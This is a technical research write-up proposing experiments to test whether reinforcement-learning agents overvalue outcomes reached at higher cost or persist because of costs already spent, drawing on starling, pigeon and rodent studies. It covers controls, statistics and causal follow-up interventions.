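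Kacelnik and colleagues describe an experiment with starlings that gives a reason to include the version with separate averages. The birds met options with waits of 5 and 10 seconds in one setting and 10 and 20 seconds in another. Given a choice between the two 10-second options, they preferred the one from the second setting, where it had been the shorter wait. Their pecking peaked at 10 seconds for both options, so they had not misjudged the wait. For every other learner, the experimenter should mix the two corridors at random within the same stretch of training, so that they share a background.

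Five cost schemes, three levels of observation and four learners make 60 cells.

### What each cell should show

The predictions below are for the premium, the extra reward that the cue from the less costly route needs before an agent is indifferent between the cues. A positive premium means the agent overvalues the cue from the costly route. The predictions follow from the learning rules and hidden states described in the last two sections, and assume that training has converged and that the agent estimates each cue's value separately.

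| Cost scheme | What the agent observes | Learner | Predicted premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty, effort, or no cost | Anything | One-step, full-return, policy gradient or shared average | 0 |
| Step penalty or no cost | Anything | Separate averages | +0.7 to +1.4 |
| Effort, equal lengths | Anything | Separate averages | +0.2 to +0.3 |
| Budget, reward one step after the cue | Budget hidden | One-step, full-return or policy gradient | 0 |
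| Budget, reward two steps after the cue | Budget hidden | One-step or full-return | −1.7 |
| Energy store | Charge hidden | One-step, full-return or policy gradient | +1.2 |
| Energy store | Charge shown, starting charge varied | One-step, full-return or policy gradient | 0 |

The figures for separate averages assume that the agent earns about 10 per visit. It then averages 10/17 ≈ 0.6 per step on the long route and 10/5 = 2 on the short one, so the cues are worth 9.4 and 8.0. The gap between them is half as large under the other convention for relative values. As before, a penalty on every step does not change the gap, so a premium of this size in the penalty condition would come from the corridor's length. The effort condition, where the lengths are equal, shows how much of the premium comes from cost.

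When the budget is hidden, the value of each cue depends on how far the reward is beyond it. If the reward is one step beyond the cue, any agent that reaches the cue has enough steps left to collect it, so both cues are worth 10. If the reward is two steps beyond, the agent sometimes reaches the cue with too few steps left. With the 10% chance of a lost step, about 17% of arrivals at the long corridor's cue have only one step left, so that cue is worth about 8.3, while the other is still worth almost exactly 10. The standard test uses one step to avoid this error, and the two-step version is useful for checking that the experiment can detect a negative premium.

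The energy store with hidden charge is a positive control, because it should produce a premium near 1.2. If a set-up fails to find that premium, its zeros elsewhere are weak evidence that no premium exists.

A recurrent agent without a counter could fall anywhere between the hidden and shown cases, depending on whether it learns to count and whether it attributes the reward to the count or the cue. Its premium with the energy store should therefore lie between 0 and 1.2.

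Theory firmly predicts a premium of zero under a step penalty only for an agent that keeps a separate value estimate for each cue. An experimenter should run such a tabular agent first, because a premium there would indicate a mistake in the code. In a deep network, the two cues share weights with the corridors that lead to them, so theory does not predict the sign of the premium. The most informative condition is therefore also the simplest, a deep one-step value learner with a step penalty and no counter.

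### Controls

The experimenter should train the agent until it has collected the same number of rewards from each cue, rather than for the same number of episodes, because unequal practice can bias the comparison in either direction. In the budget condition, only about 88% of attempts on the long corridor reach the cue with a step to spare, so the long corridor needs roughly 13% more episodes than the short one. Marsh and colleagues also gave their birds an equal number of rewarded trials with each key.

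The delay between cue and reward must also be the same for both cues. If the red cue came two steps before its reward and the blue cue came one step before, the blue cue would be worth more for reasons unrelated to its history.

Networks can favour one colour from the start, so the experiment should train each agent twice from the same random starting weights, with the colours swapped the second time, and average the two premiums. A bias towards blue raises one premium and lowers the other by about the same amount, so it cancels in the average. Zentall describes an experiment that dealt with this problem in pigeons by measuring each bird's preference between two feeders before training. In training, thirty pecks opened the feeder the bird liked less, and one peck opened the other. Preference for the less-liked feeder rose by 20.5%, compared with 0.5% in a control group where each feeder followed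 both requirements equally often. In an agent version of that control, each cue would follow each corridor half of the time. The premium should then be zero, and its spread across agents shows how noisy the measurement is.

The no-cost condition tests whether a premium depends on cost. Subtracting its premium from the premium in the step-penalty condition gives the part that the penalty caused.

Zentall points out that a pigeon might learn to expect a particular colour after many pecks and then, in the test, choose whichever colour fits the number of pecks it has just made. Clement and colleagues therefore started some test trials with 20 pecks, some with one and some with none, and the pigeons preferred the 20-peck cue in all three cases. An agent with a memory or a step counter could learn the same kind of expectation, so it should face the test after 0, 4 and 16 steps through a neutral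 corridor. If it prefers blue after 16 steps and red after 4, it is matching the cue to the length of the walk rather than consistently valuing one cue more.

If an agent sees a counter, and the blue cue always appears at a reading of 16 and the red cue at 4, it will have seen at most one of the cues at any reading used in the test. The experimenter should start some training episodes with the counter already advanced, or with the budget or battery partly used, and run the test at a reading that the agent has seen with both cues.

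### Measuring the strength of a preference

The share of choices that go to the costly cue is a natural but misleading measure. A greedy agent always takes the cue with the higher estimate, so even the tiny differences mentioned earlier make it pick the same cue every time. Among 20 agents with no preference, at least 14 will still pick the same cue by chance about one time in nine.

The share of agents that choose the costly cue also combines the size of the effect with its variation between agents. Suppose the premium is normally distributed across agents, with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. About 75% of greedy agents will then choose the costly cue. If the standard deviation is 0.05, about 98% will, with the same average premium. An average of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005 would also give 98%, for an effect a tenth as large.

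The percentage of times an agent chooses one cue over another does not, alone, show how much more it values that cue. If the agent chooses at random in proportion to exponentiated values, the percentage also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. With a value gap of 0.1, such an agent chooses the better cue 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 52% of the time at a temperature of 1. Percentages from animals, including people, have the same weakness. For example, Zentall reports that people preferred shapes that had followed 20 mouse clicks over shapes that had followed one in 65.2% of choices.

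A better measure is how much it takes to cancel the preference. Pompilio and Kacelnik did this with starlings in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* (2005). When food came after 10 seconds from either of two keys, the birds strongly preferred the key they had learned about when hungry. They were indifferent when that key's delay was 17.5 seconds, so having been hungry during learning was worth about 7.5 seconds of extra waiting.

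For an agent, the displayed bonus serves the same purpose. The experimenter sets the bonus on the costly cue to 0 and raises the bonus on the cheap cue from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.01, testing each cue on both sides of the room. The premium is the cheap cue's bonus at the point where the agent switches to that cue or, for an agent with a stochastic policy, where it picks each cue half the time. A forward-looking agent should switch at about 0, while an agent willing to give up as much as 0.3 in bonus for the costly cue switches at 0.3.

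This only works if the agent reads the bonus correctly. An agent that responds to half of the displayed bonus will need twice as much to switch, which doubles its apparent premium. The experimenter can check for this with the filler cues. The agent should switch from a filler worth 11 to the blue cue when the bonus on the blue cue reaches 1. If it switches at a different bonus, the experimenter can rescale the premium.

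The experimenter should also read out the agent's value estimate for each cue on its own, with a bonus of 0, and compare it with the true value of 9.75. Kacelnik and colleagues use a behavioural version of this measure in starlings, the time a bird takes to respond to an option presented alone. This time predicts how often the bird will later choose that option, and they consider it more sensitive than the choices themselves. In an agent, the difference between the estimates for the two cues should match the premium. If the estimates are equal but the premium is not zero, the bias comes from how the network handles two cues at once, or from an actor that does not follow its critic. The policy-gradient agent has no value estimates to read, so its switching point is the only evidence.

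### How many agents, and what counts as a null result

The sample size is the number of independently trained agents, usually called seeds after the number that sets each agent's random start. A thousand test choices by one agent measure that agent precisely, but they count as only one observation of what the training method produces.

Suppose that the premium varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 seeds, the standard error of the average is

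0.15 / √20 ≈ 0.034

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side. An experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true premium of 0.1, which is 1% of the reward. The standard deviation of 0.15 is only an assumption, and the control group in which each cue follows both corridors can replace it with a measurement. If it turned out to be 0.5, the same precision would take about 220 seeds.

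The 60 cells need 2,400 training runs, plus the controls, with 20 seeds per cell and two runs per seed for the colour swap. The runs are small, but about three of the 60 cells would reach significance at the 5% level by chance even if none had any effect. The experimenter should name the main cell in advance and treat surprising results in other cells as a reason to repeat those cells with new seeds.

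A nonsignificant result is not enough to establish a null result, because a noisy experiment will often miss a real effect. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a premium would matter. One reasonable threshold is 0.25, the penalty for a single step, because an agent with a smaller premium would not take an extra step to get the costly cue. The result is null if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.25 and 0.25. With 20 seeds and the assumed spread, this requires an average premium within about 0.19 of zero. If the interval crosses either limit, the experiment is inconclusive and needs more seeds.

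The agents must also have learned the task. If training stops too soon, the premium could be zero because both cues are valued at 6 instead of 9.75. Zentall and Singer attributed an earlier failure to replicate the effect with pigeons to too little training, and Vasconcelos and Urcuioli ran their 60 extra sessions to answer them. With agents, the experimenter can avoid this dispute by saving copies of each agent throughout training and measuring the premium in all of them. An effect of inaccurate early estimates should shrink as both values approach 9.75, whereas the premium in the hidden-charge condition should settle near 1.2.

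## An experiment on whether spent costs make an agent persist

In the second experiment, the persistence test, the agent chooses partway through an episode whether to continue or quit. The experimenter has to vary the spent cost while holding the remaining cost and the remaining budget fixed.

Animal experiments do not always separate the cost already spent from the cost that remains. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that learned that food took 30 pecks at a green light and 10 at a red one. After 10 pecks at green, for example, they could make the remaining 20 or switch to red and make 10. They generally stayed with green. But in this design, each peck at green also reduced the number still needed there.

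### A schedule with a known best policy

Navarro and Fantino (2005) gave pigeons a task whose best policy can be calculated exactly. As *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2016) describes it, a pigeon pecked one key for food. The required number of pecks was 10 with probability 1/2, 40 with probability 1/4, and 80 or 160 with probability 1/8 each. A peck on a second key ended the trial and started a new one with a new draw.

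A bird that never quits needs on average

½·10 + ¼·40 + ⅛·80 + ⅛·160 = 45 pecks per reward

A bird that quits after 10 unrewarded pecks gets food on half of its attempts, so it needs 10 / ½ = 20 pecks per reward, or 21 counting the peck on the second key to restart. Quitting later takes more pecks per reward.

| Policy | Average pecks per attempt | Chance of food per attempt | Pecks per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
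| Quit after 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 20 |
| Quit after 40 | 25 | 3/4 | 33.3 |
| Quit after 80 | 35 | 7/8 | 40 |
| Never quit | 45 | 1 | 45 |

The pecks already made are evidence here of how many remain. If a bird never quits, the expected number of pecks still to come is 45 at the start, 70 after 10 unrewarded pecks and 80 after 40, because going unrewarded makes a long requirement more likely.

Continuing past 10 pecks is sometimes the best choice. If an agent has strayed to s pecks, where s is between 10 and 40, going on to 40 takes 40 − s more pecks and brings food half the time. Otherwise the agent can restart, which takes another 20 pecks on average. Continuing therefore takes (40 − s) + 10 pecks on average, which is less than the 20 for restarting at once when s is above 30. So the best policy is to quit at 25 pecks and continue at 35. The same reasoning favours continuing between 70 and 80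 pecks and between 140 and 160. Agents that explore at random will stray past 10 fairly often, so an experimenter who counted all their later continuations as errors would overstate their persistence.

In one condition of Navarro and Fantino's experiment, the food key changed from white to red after 10 pecks, to blue after 40 and to green after 80. All the birds quit after 10 pecks in this condition, but three of the four kept pecking when the key stayed the same colour throughout.

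Navarro and Fantino counted the uncued persistence as a sunk-cost error. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* disputes this, because the birds had no signal that continuing had become a bad choice. People who commit the error usually have such a signal. In a scenario by Arkes and Blumer, a company has spent 90% of the budget for a radar-proof plane when a rival starts selling a better one. Many people choose to finish the plane anyway, though most would not start the project if no money had been spent.

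The calculation for an artificial agent supports the objection. An agent with no counter and no memory receives the same observation at every peck. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it must either always persist or always quit. Always quitting earns nothing, so it should persist, at an average of 45 pecks per reward. If it can act at random, its best policy is to quit with a probability of about 5% after each unrewarded peck, which lowers the average to about 38. Three of the four uncued birds behaved as such an agent should. Their persistence could come from state aliasing, without any influence from the pecks already made.

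The size of the loss seems to matter too. Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, found that pigeons persisted when persisting slightly raised the average number of pecks, but not when it was clearly worse. A weak sunk-cost effect or an inability to learn small differences would explain this equally well.

The schedule is a good first test for an artificial agent because the best policy is known. An agent that sees a counter should learn to quit after 10 pecks and approach an average of 20 pecks per reward. If it doesn't, it hasn't learned the task well enough for its persistence to be good evidence of an effect of spent costs.

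### Why longer runs look more committed

Records of ordinary runs can't replace the special task. Comparing how often agents finish after spending different amounts produces sunk-cost effects where there are none, because the runs most likely to be abandoned drop out early.

Suppose half of the runs quit with probability 0.05 at each step and the other half with probability 0.30, and that spent cost has no influence on any of them. The chance that a run completes its first five steps is

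½·0.95⁵ + ½·0.70⁵ ≈ ½·0.774 + ½·0.168 ≈ 0.47

By then, 77% of the persistent runs are left and only 17% of the others, so persistent runs make up 82% of the survivors. The chance that a survivor completes five more steps is

0.82·0.774 + 0.18·0.168 ≈ 0.67

| Steps completed | Persistent runs among survivors | Average chance of quitting at the next step | Chance of completing five more |
|---|---|---|---|
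| 0 | 50% | 17.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 82% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 95% | 6.1% | 75% |

In trained agents, the two kinds of run in such a mixture could come from, for example, different random starts, easy and hard tasks, or different internal states of one recurrent network.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) used this argument in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* against a study by Sweis and colleagues (2018), which reported that mice, rats and people were all sensitive to sunk costs. The rodents visited four "restaurants" in turn, each with a different flavour of food, where a tone signalled a wait of 1 to 30 seconds. People waited for videos. Total time was limited, and both rodents and people could leave after accepting a wait. With the same time left to wait, all three species were more likely to stay if they had already waited longer.

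In Ott and colleagues' model, an animal starts each trial with a willingness to wait, which varies around 18 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. The animal accepts an offer if its willingness exceeds the wait. Its willingness then drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds for each second that passes, and the animal leaves if its willingness falls below the time remaining. This rule doesn't use the time already waited, so the threshold for leaving is 10 seconds both 5 seconds into a 15-second wait and 15 seconds into a 25-second wait.

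Only an unusually willing animal accepts a 25-second wait. With these settings, willingness at the start averages about 27 seconds in accepted 25-second trials and about 20 seconds in accepted 15-second trials. Animals in the longer trials are therefore further from leaving when 10 seconds remain, and the simulated data show the same pattern as the data from real animals.

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), a team that includes Sweis, defended the original result in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. They reran the model with simulated animals that accepted every offer. This reduced the differences in starting willingness, but the sunk-cost pattern was at least as strong. Across 36 combinations of the two noise settings, the strength of selection on starting willingness did not predict the strength of the pattern (p = 0.32). They trace the pattern instead to two other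 features of the model: the threshold for leaving falls by one second every second, and nothing stops willingness from drifting upward. They argue that both features make the decision depend on time already spent, which is what sunk-cost sensitivity means.

The reply shows that selection at the moment of acceptance is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that the simulated animal responds to spent time. With 10 seconds left, the threshold is 10 seconds whether the animal has waited 5 seconds or 15, so it depends only on the time left. Selection also continues during the wait, because animals whose willingness drifts down leave and those whose willingness drifts up stay. Ott and colleagues included this in their argument, but Redish and colleagues measured only selection on starting willingness.

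Redish and colleagues have a stronger case about the animals themselves. They compared the model with data from 208 mice and 46 rats and found a poor fit. For the mice, the model could match the strength of the sunk-cost pattern only by mispredicting how the chance of finishing depends on the time remaining. They also point out that time an animal spent deciding whether to accept an offer did not make it less likely to quit later, even though that time came out of the same limited total. So the animals may have a sunk-cost bias, but records of when they quit can't establish it.

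Ott and colleagues propose replacing the offered time with an unrelated one at a random moment during the wait. In their simulations, this removed the pattern from the original model but not from a second model, whose willingness to wait rose by one second for every second waited. Neither team reports trying it on animals.

### Assigning the spent cost at random

An experimenter can apply the same remedy to an artificial agent more thoroughly, by deciding how much each run spends. Each episode starts on a treadmill, a stretch where the only available action is to take a step and the view does not change. Each step carries a penalty of 0.25. After s steps a door opens into a room that displays the number of steps to the goal (n), the reward for quitting now (q) and the number of steps left in the budget (b). The agent chooses once. If it quits, it receives q and the episode ends. If it continues,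 it walks the n steps at the same penalty and receives 10. Continuing is therefore worth

10 − 0.25·n

which is 8 when the goal is eight steps away.

The agent cannot quit on the treadmill, so no runs drop out. In the example with the two kinds of run, forcing all of them through the first five steps would leave the mixture at 50–50, and the chance of completing five more would again be 47%.

During training, the environment draws s between 0 and 32, n between 2 and 16, and q between 0 and 16, independently of one another and of b. If long treadmills tended to come before nearby goals, spent cost would be evidence of quality, as in Baliga and Ely's model, and the agent would be right to persist.

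Pigeons seem to learn such associations. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* reports an experiment in which four birds pecked a key 20 times and then chose between that key and one that required fewer pecks. The birds showed a sunk-cost effect only when their training had included trials in which work on the first key produced food. With four birds the result is preliminary, but it suggests checking that training rewards an agent equally often after short and long treadmills.

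The experimenter freezes the agent's weights, sets n to 8 and b to 20, and uses treadmills of 0, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The total budget rises with the length of the treadmill, so the agent always has 20 steps left at the door. For each length, the experimenter raises q from 0 to 16 in small steps and records the value at which the agent switches from continuing to quitting. This switching value plays the same role as the premium in the outcome test. A forward-looking agent should switch at 8 after every treadmill. Testing only one q could miss a bias. For example, an agent that switches at 8 and one that switches at 8.4 both continue when q is 2.

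As in the outcome test, one version of the agent should see a counter of steps taken and another should have a recurrent network. A version with neither has to make the same choice after every treadmill, so it is useful only for catching mistakes in the code.

If the agent has a counter, the experimenter can skip the treadmill in the test and start the agent in the room with the counter set to any value it met in training. A recurrent agent has to walk the treadmill, because its memory of it forms step by step. The experimenter should also run a copy of each test that replaces the network's internal state at the door with the state it has after a treadmill of zero steps. If the switching price still depends on s in these copies, the set-up is leaking information about the treadmill through something other than memory.

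Redish and colleagues found that deliberation time did not count as a sunk cost. In their view, animals become sensitive to spent time only after they have committed to an offer, and the agent on the treadmill has not committed to one. In a further version of the experiment, the agent therefore first sees an offer with a distance and decides whether to accept it. If it accepts, the environment draws the treadmill length, and at the door it replaces the original distance with a new random one. Accepting still selects the more willing runs, but because the treadmill length is drawn afterwards, this selection is the same at every length.

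A language model's history is in its transcript, so an experimenter can set how much the model has spent by writing the earlier part of the transcript. Completed tool calls for an unrelated errand add spent cost without changing the current task's prospects, though they may still distract the model. Failed attempts at the current task would be a poor choice because they suggest that the task is hard. A control transcript of the same length that describes the errand as free of charge would show how much of any effect comes from length alone.

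### Turning persistence into one number

Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, describe an agent that treats quitting as if it cost a fraction λ of everything already spent. If K is the spent cost and V is the expected payoff from continuing, the agent continues when

V ≥ −λ·K

A forward-looking agent has λ = 0. An agent with λ = 1 feels the whole of its past spending again when it quits.

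Their example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs $3 and the second $4. An unbiased gambler plays once, for an expected gain of about $0.33, and then stops because a second round would lose about $0.67 on average. A gambler with λ = 1/3 who has lost the first round treats quitting as a loss of $1, and so prefers to play on.

That gambler is naive, meaning unaware of the bias. A sophisticated gambler foresees the second round, calculates that starting will lose $0.11 on average, and never plays. Sophisticated agents therefore quit too early or do not start. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this lowers their expected payoff by at most λ/(1 + λ) of the final reward, which is 0.91 for a reward of 10 and λ = 0.1. No such bound holds for naive agents. In one construction, each new step costs exactly λ times what the agent has spent so far, so the agent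 always takes one more. With a reward of 10 and λ = 0.1, its expected loss grows to about 27 after 25 such steps.

A trained agent could look sophisticated without foresight. If it tends to overstay, it will learn from full returns that starting long tasks loses reward, and will avoid them. Low quitting rates would then be rare in its records even though its λ is high. The treadmill prevents this because the agent cannot decline to start. The single choice at the door removes the difference between naive and sophisticated agents, since there is no later decision to foresee.

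With a reward of q for quitting, the rule becomes V ≥ q − λK, so the switching price is

q* = V + λ·K

The experimenter can plot the switching price against the penalty already incurred, and the slope is λ. The table shows what three agents should do when the goal is eight steps away.

| Steps on the treadmill | Penalty paid (K) | Switching price, λ = 0 | Switching price, λ = 0.1 | Switching price, λ = −1 |
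|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 8.2 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 | 8.8 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues consider only λ ≥ 0, but the fit should allow negative values. The last column shows the correct behaviour for an agent whose step costs are deducted only when it succeeds, so the experimenter has to judge a fitted λ against the best policy for the agent's cost scheme.

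This gives the experiment two positive controls, which serve the same purpose as the energy store in the outcome test. The result should be −1 for an agent trained with charges on success, and 0.1 for an agent trained in an environment that actually charges 0.1·K for quitting.

Many agents choose at random with probabilities that depend on value, and for them a logistic regression uses all of the choices at once. The experimenter varies n as well as s and q and fits

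log-odds of continuing = a − b·q − d·(0.25·n) + e·(0.25·s)

An agent that reads the display correctly has b = d, and λ is e/b. With b = d = 2 and e = 0.2, for example, λ is 0.1. If b and d differ, the agent is misreading either the reward for quitting or the distance, and the experimenter should report both e/b and e/d. The experimenter can usually read the probabilities directly from the network instead of sampling choices. For an agent that learns Q, the difference between its estimates for continuing and quitting can replace the log-odds.

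The pigeon schedule offers a second way to measure λ. An agent that has made s pecks, between 10 and 40, loses 30 − s pecks on average by continuing instead of restarting. A naive agent with bias λ accepts this loss if it is no more than λ·s, so it switches from quitting to continuing at

s* = 30 / (1 + λ)

The experimenter shows the agent a counter, places the agent at different points in the schedule and finds where it switches. An unbiased agent switches at 30 pecks, one with λ = 0.1 at about 27 and one with λ = 0.5 at 20. Between 40 and 80 pecks, the switch point is 70/(1 + λ), which gives a second estimate of λ to check the first.

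By the same formula, an agent would need λ of at least 2 to continue after exactly 10 pecks. All the cued pigeons quit there, which rules out only a very large bias, because pigeons with λ = 1 would also have quit.

If each switching price has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed for the outcome test, the slope for a single agent has a standard error of about 0.025. With 20 independently trained agents, the standard error falls to about 0.006 and the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.012. The interval would be wider if the agents differed in their true λ.

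A λ of 0.03 raises the switching price after 32 steps by about 0.25, the one-step threshold from the outcome test, so a smaller λ is negligible in episodes of this length. Kleinberg and colleagues' construction is a reason to set a smaller cutoff for λ in agents that will work on much longer tasks.

λ also summarizes the effect well only if the effect grows in proportion to the spent cost. If the switching price rises after 8 steps and then stays level, or falls before it rises, the slope will average over these changes and may be near zero. The experimenter should therefore report the four prices alongside λ.

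## Finding the cause of a positive result and what it says about the agent's preferences

Several of the mechanisms in the earlier sections could produce a premium well above zero in the outcome test or a λ well above zero in the persistence test, so the experimenter needs follow-up experiments to find the cause. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) recommends changing something for which the rival explanations predict different results. In one of its examples, a red and a blue agent step left or right together. One leads and the other copies it, apart from occasional random moves. From watching alone, the probability that blue leads is 0.5. When the experimenters forced red to step left and blue stepped right, that probability rose to 0.82.

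### Six interventions, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest intervention is to replace the agent's recurrent memory at the moment of the test with the memory from an episode with no spent cost. If a persistence effect vanishes, that memory carried the influence of spent cost. A premium in the outcome test should remain, because training stored it in the weights.

Clearing an agent's memory may not erase all its information about the past. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent with no internal memory to turn one way at the end of a corridor if the first tile was grass and the other way if it was sand. It turned correctly about 98% of the time. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall partway along, it turned correctly 11% of the time after grass and less than 1% after sand. The agent had stored the cue in its position by walking along a different wall for each tile.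 An agent with internal memory still turned correctly after the push. A language-model agent could similarly keep a record of its spending in a notes file, which clearing its context would not erase.

The check that takes the next least compute is to copy the agent, unfreeze the weights and continue training it in the test setting, with enough random choices that it tries both options. Most effects should fade there, because the reward in the test doesn't depend on how many steps or how much compute the agent has already used. Fading alone is little evidence about the cause, since training would also weaken a preference that the reward does not support. Training a second copy further on the original task is more informative. If the effect shrinks there too, the agent's estimates had not settled. If it grows, a hidden time limit may be the cause. Pardo and colleagues found that, early in training,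 agents without a clock often did as well as agents with one, but then levelled off, because better agents reach the time limit more often.

The other four interventions require training new agents from the start. Showing the agent its remaining budget or battery charge adds one input. The starting level has to vary, as explained earlier, so that the agent can tell the charge apart from the cue. An agent that sees its budget may still be right to behave differently late in an episode. In a task by Pardo and colleagues, a car is nine slots from an exit. At each step it can stay in a queue, which advances it with probability 0.5, or overtake, which advances it with probability 0.8 and crashes it with probability 0.1. With nine steps left, the chance of reaching the exit is about 0.13 if the car always overtakes and 0.002 if it always stays in the queue. With unlimited time, the chances are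 about 0.35 and 1. Taking more risks as the budget runs out is therefore not evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

Replacing the bootstrapped critic with one that learns from full returns changes the learning rule but not what the agent observes. Together with showing the budget, it separates several causes:

- If either change removes the effect, value was leaking past a hidden limit through one-step updates.
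- If only showing the budget removes it, the agent was averaging over situations that it could not tell apart.
- If only the full-return critic removes it, the error came from bootstrapping itself, for example from taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

Before retraining, the experimenter can fit both kinds of critic to recorded episodes from the frozen agent and compare them. The difference between their value estimates is the λ-discrepancy of Allen and colleagues, which is reliable only once both critics have converged. Training on full returns can also create an effect, as in the investment example.

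Sharing the normaliser gives all contexts one reference point. This is a single average over both corridors for an average-reward agent, and one standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts for GRPO. In the earlier example of a model with one general tendency to continue or quit, dividing by each group's own standard deviation (0.5 or 2) pushed the model towards continuing when it should have quit. Dividing every group by a shared value of about 1.3 gives a net push of about −0.4, so the model learns to quit.

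Making cost independent of quality in training takes the most work of any intervention, because it means rebuilding the training tasks. Déletang and colleagues show why it can be worth doing. They trained one agent in mazes where the reward was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. They trained another on all four combinations of floor and side. Both found the reward about 99% of the time in mazes with the first agent's pairing. When the reward was placed at random, the first agent went to the correct side only about half of the time, because it was following the floor. The second was still right more than 99% of the time. An agent that has only seen long routes lead to good outcomes may likewise be choosing routes by their length.

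The treadmill task already draws cost independently of everything else, so this intervention matters mainly for agents trained on other tasks.

### What each cause predicts

The table gives derived predictions of what would happen to an effect under each intervention. The predictions in the memory column are for a recurrent agent that sees no step counter. Brackets show where the effect would appear.

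| Suspected cause | Clear memory | Train on in the test setting | Show budget or charge | Full-return critic | Share the normaliser | Make cost independent of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden charge (outcome test) | Stays | Fades | Gone | Stays | Stays | Gone |
| Value leaking past a hidden limit (persists too long whatever it has spent) | Stays | Fades | Gone | Gone | Stays | Stays |
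| Maximum over noisy estimates (outcome test, if choices remain after the cue) | Stays | Fades | Stays | Gone | Stays | Stays |
| Estimates not yet settled (outcome test) | Stays | Fades, also on the original task | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Separate average reward for each context (outcome test) | Stays | Fades | Stays | Stays | Gone | Stays |
| Spent cost as evidence of quality (persistence test) | Gone | Fades | Stays | Stays or grows | Stays | Gone |
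| Network feature that tracks steps taken (persistence test) | Gone | Fades | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Reward that favours costly paths (persistence test) | Gone | Stays if the reward is unchanged | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

An experimenter can check these predictions by building agents whose positive result has a known cause and running them through all six interventions. Déletang and colleagues used a similar method to classify an unknown agent. They trained one agent to prefer red rewards and another to prefer green ones, then used the behaviour of both to interpret a single choice by the unknown agent. They warn that without such a reference group, claims about what an agent would have done have no basis.

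Suppose a recurrent agent, trained on somebody else's version of the treadmill task, has a λ of 0.10. With 20 agents per condition and the noise assumed earlier, the difference between two conditions has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.017. The follow-ups give these invented results:

| Intervention | λ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Clear memory | 0.00 |
| Train on in the original task | 0.10 |
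| Train on in the test setting | 0.01 |
| Show the budget | 0.10 |
| Full-return critic | 0.11 |
| Share the normaliser | 0.10 |
| Make cost independent of quality | 0.01 |

Clearing memory removes the effect, so only the last three causes in the larger table remain. The effect persists after further training on the original task, so it is not an early error that practice corrects. An effect caused by a feature that tracks steps, or by a reward that favours costly paths, would have persisted after the last intervention, but this effect did not. The agent was therefore treating spent cost as evidence of quality. The experimenter can confirm this in the training records, where an agent with a λ of 0.10 should have met goals with about 0.8 more reward after a treadmill with a penalty of 8 than after no treadmill.

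Two causes can act at once. For example, the average-reward agent with separate averages would have a premium of about 2.5 in the energy-store condition with its charge hidden, if the value at the start of each cycle is set to zero. Showing the charge would reduce the premium to about 1.4, sharing the average would reduce it to about 1.2, and doing both would eliminate it. An experimenter who tried only one intervention at a time might conclude that neither addressed the cause, so interventions that shrink the effect are worth combining.

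### When an effect is not a preference

An effect that disappears when the agent observes more comes from missing information. The charging robot that went to the green light wanted to add charge throughout, but it was wrong about which light would add more. An agent that uses spent cost as evidence makes a similar mistake, except that its inference was correct in training and became wrong when the experimenter broke the link between spent cost and what it had indicated.

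Errors from bootstrapping or too little practice are also mistakes about future reward, but better observation does not fix them. With separate averages, however, each value is correct within its own context, and the error comes from comparing values across contexts.

The agent loses reward in all of these cases, but the cause affects how we should expect it to behave in other settings. An effect caused by a hidden budget should disappear in any setting where the agent has learned to read its budget. A preference for paths that take more steps or compute should appear wherever the agent knows how much it has used.

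### Utility over outcomes and over paths

A utility function over outcomes assigns a number to each result an agent could end up with, so two routes to the same result are worth the same, apart from step and compute costs. A utility function over paths assigns a number to the whole sequence of events, so a hiker can prefer reaching a summit on foot to reaching it by cable car. A preference between options depends on history only if the past changes the difference in their values. Past rewards in an ordinary return don't change that difference, because they add the same amount to every option.

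Suppose two corridors of equal length lead to the same room. The penalties add up to 1 in the first corridor and 2 in the second. In the room, the agent can collect a reward of 10 or accept a buyout. It accepts any buyout above 10 after the first corridor, but only buyouts above 12 after the second. The agent therefore values the same reward at 10 after one corridor and at 12 after the other.

To interpret a positive result, the experimenter places the agent at a fork where it can see both penalties and lets it choose a path. By the agent's own later valuations, the low-penalty path is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the high-penalty path 12 − 2 = 10. If it chooses the high-penalty path, its preference over paths is consistent. It earns 8 instead of 9 each time, but by its own ranking it chose the better path. If it chooses the low-penalty path, it overvalues the outcome only after incurring the larger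 penalty, so its ranking changes over time, as it does for the naive agents of Kleinberg and colleagues.

A single choice at the fork is too coarse for small effects. An agent with a λ of 0.1 would value the outcome only 0.1 more after an extra cost of 1, so it should choose the cheap path even if its preference is consistent. The experimenter should instead find the bonus on the cheap path that makes the agent indifferent. If the costly path costs ΔK more, this is

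−ΔK for an agent that ignores spent cost at the fork

(λ − 1)·ΔK for an agent with a consistent preference for costly paths

With ΔK = 8 and λ = 0.1, these are −8 and −7.2. In the example with values of 10 and 12, λ = 2 and ΔK = 1, so they are −1 and +1.

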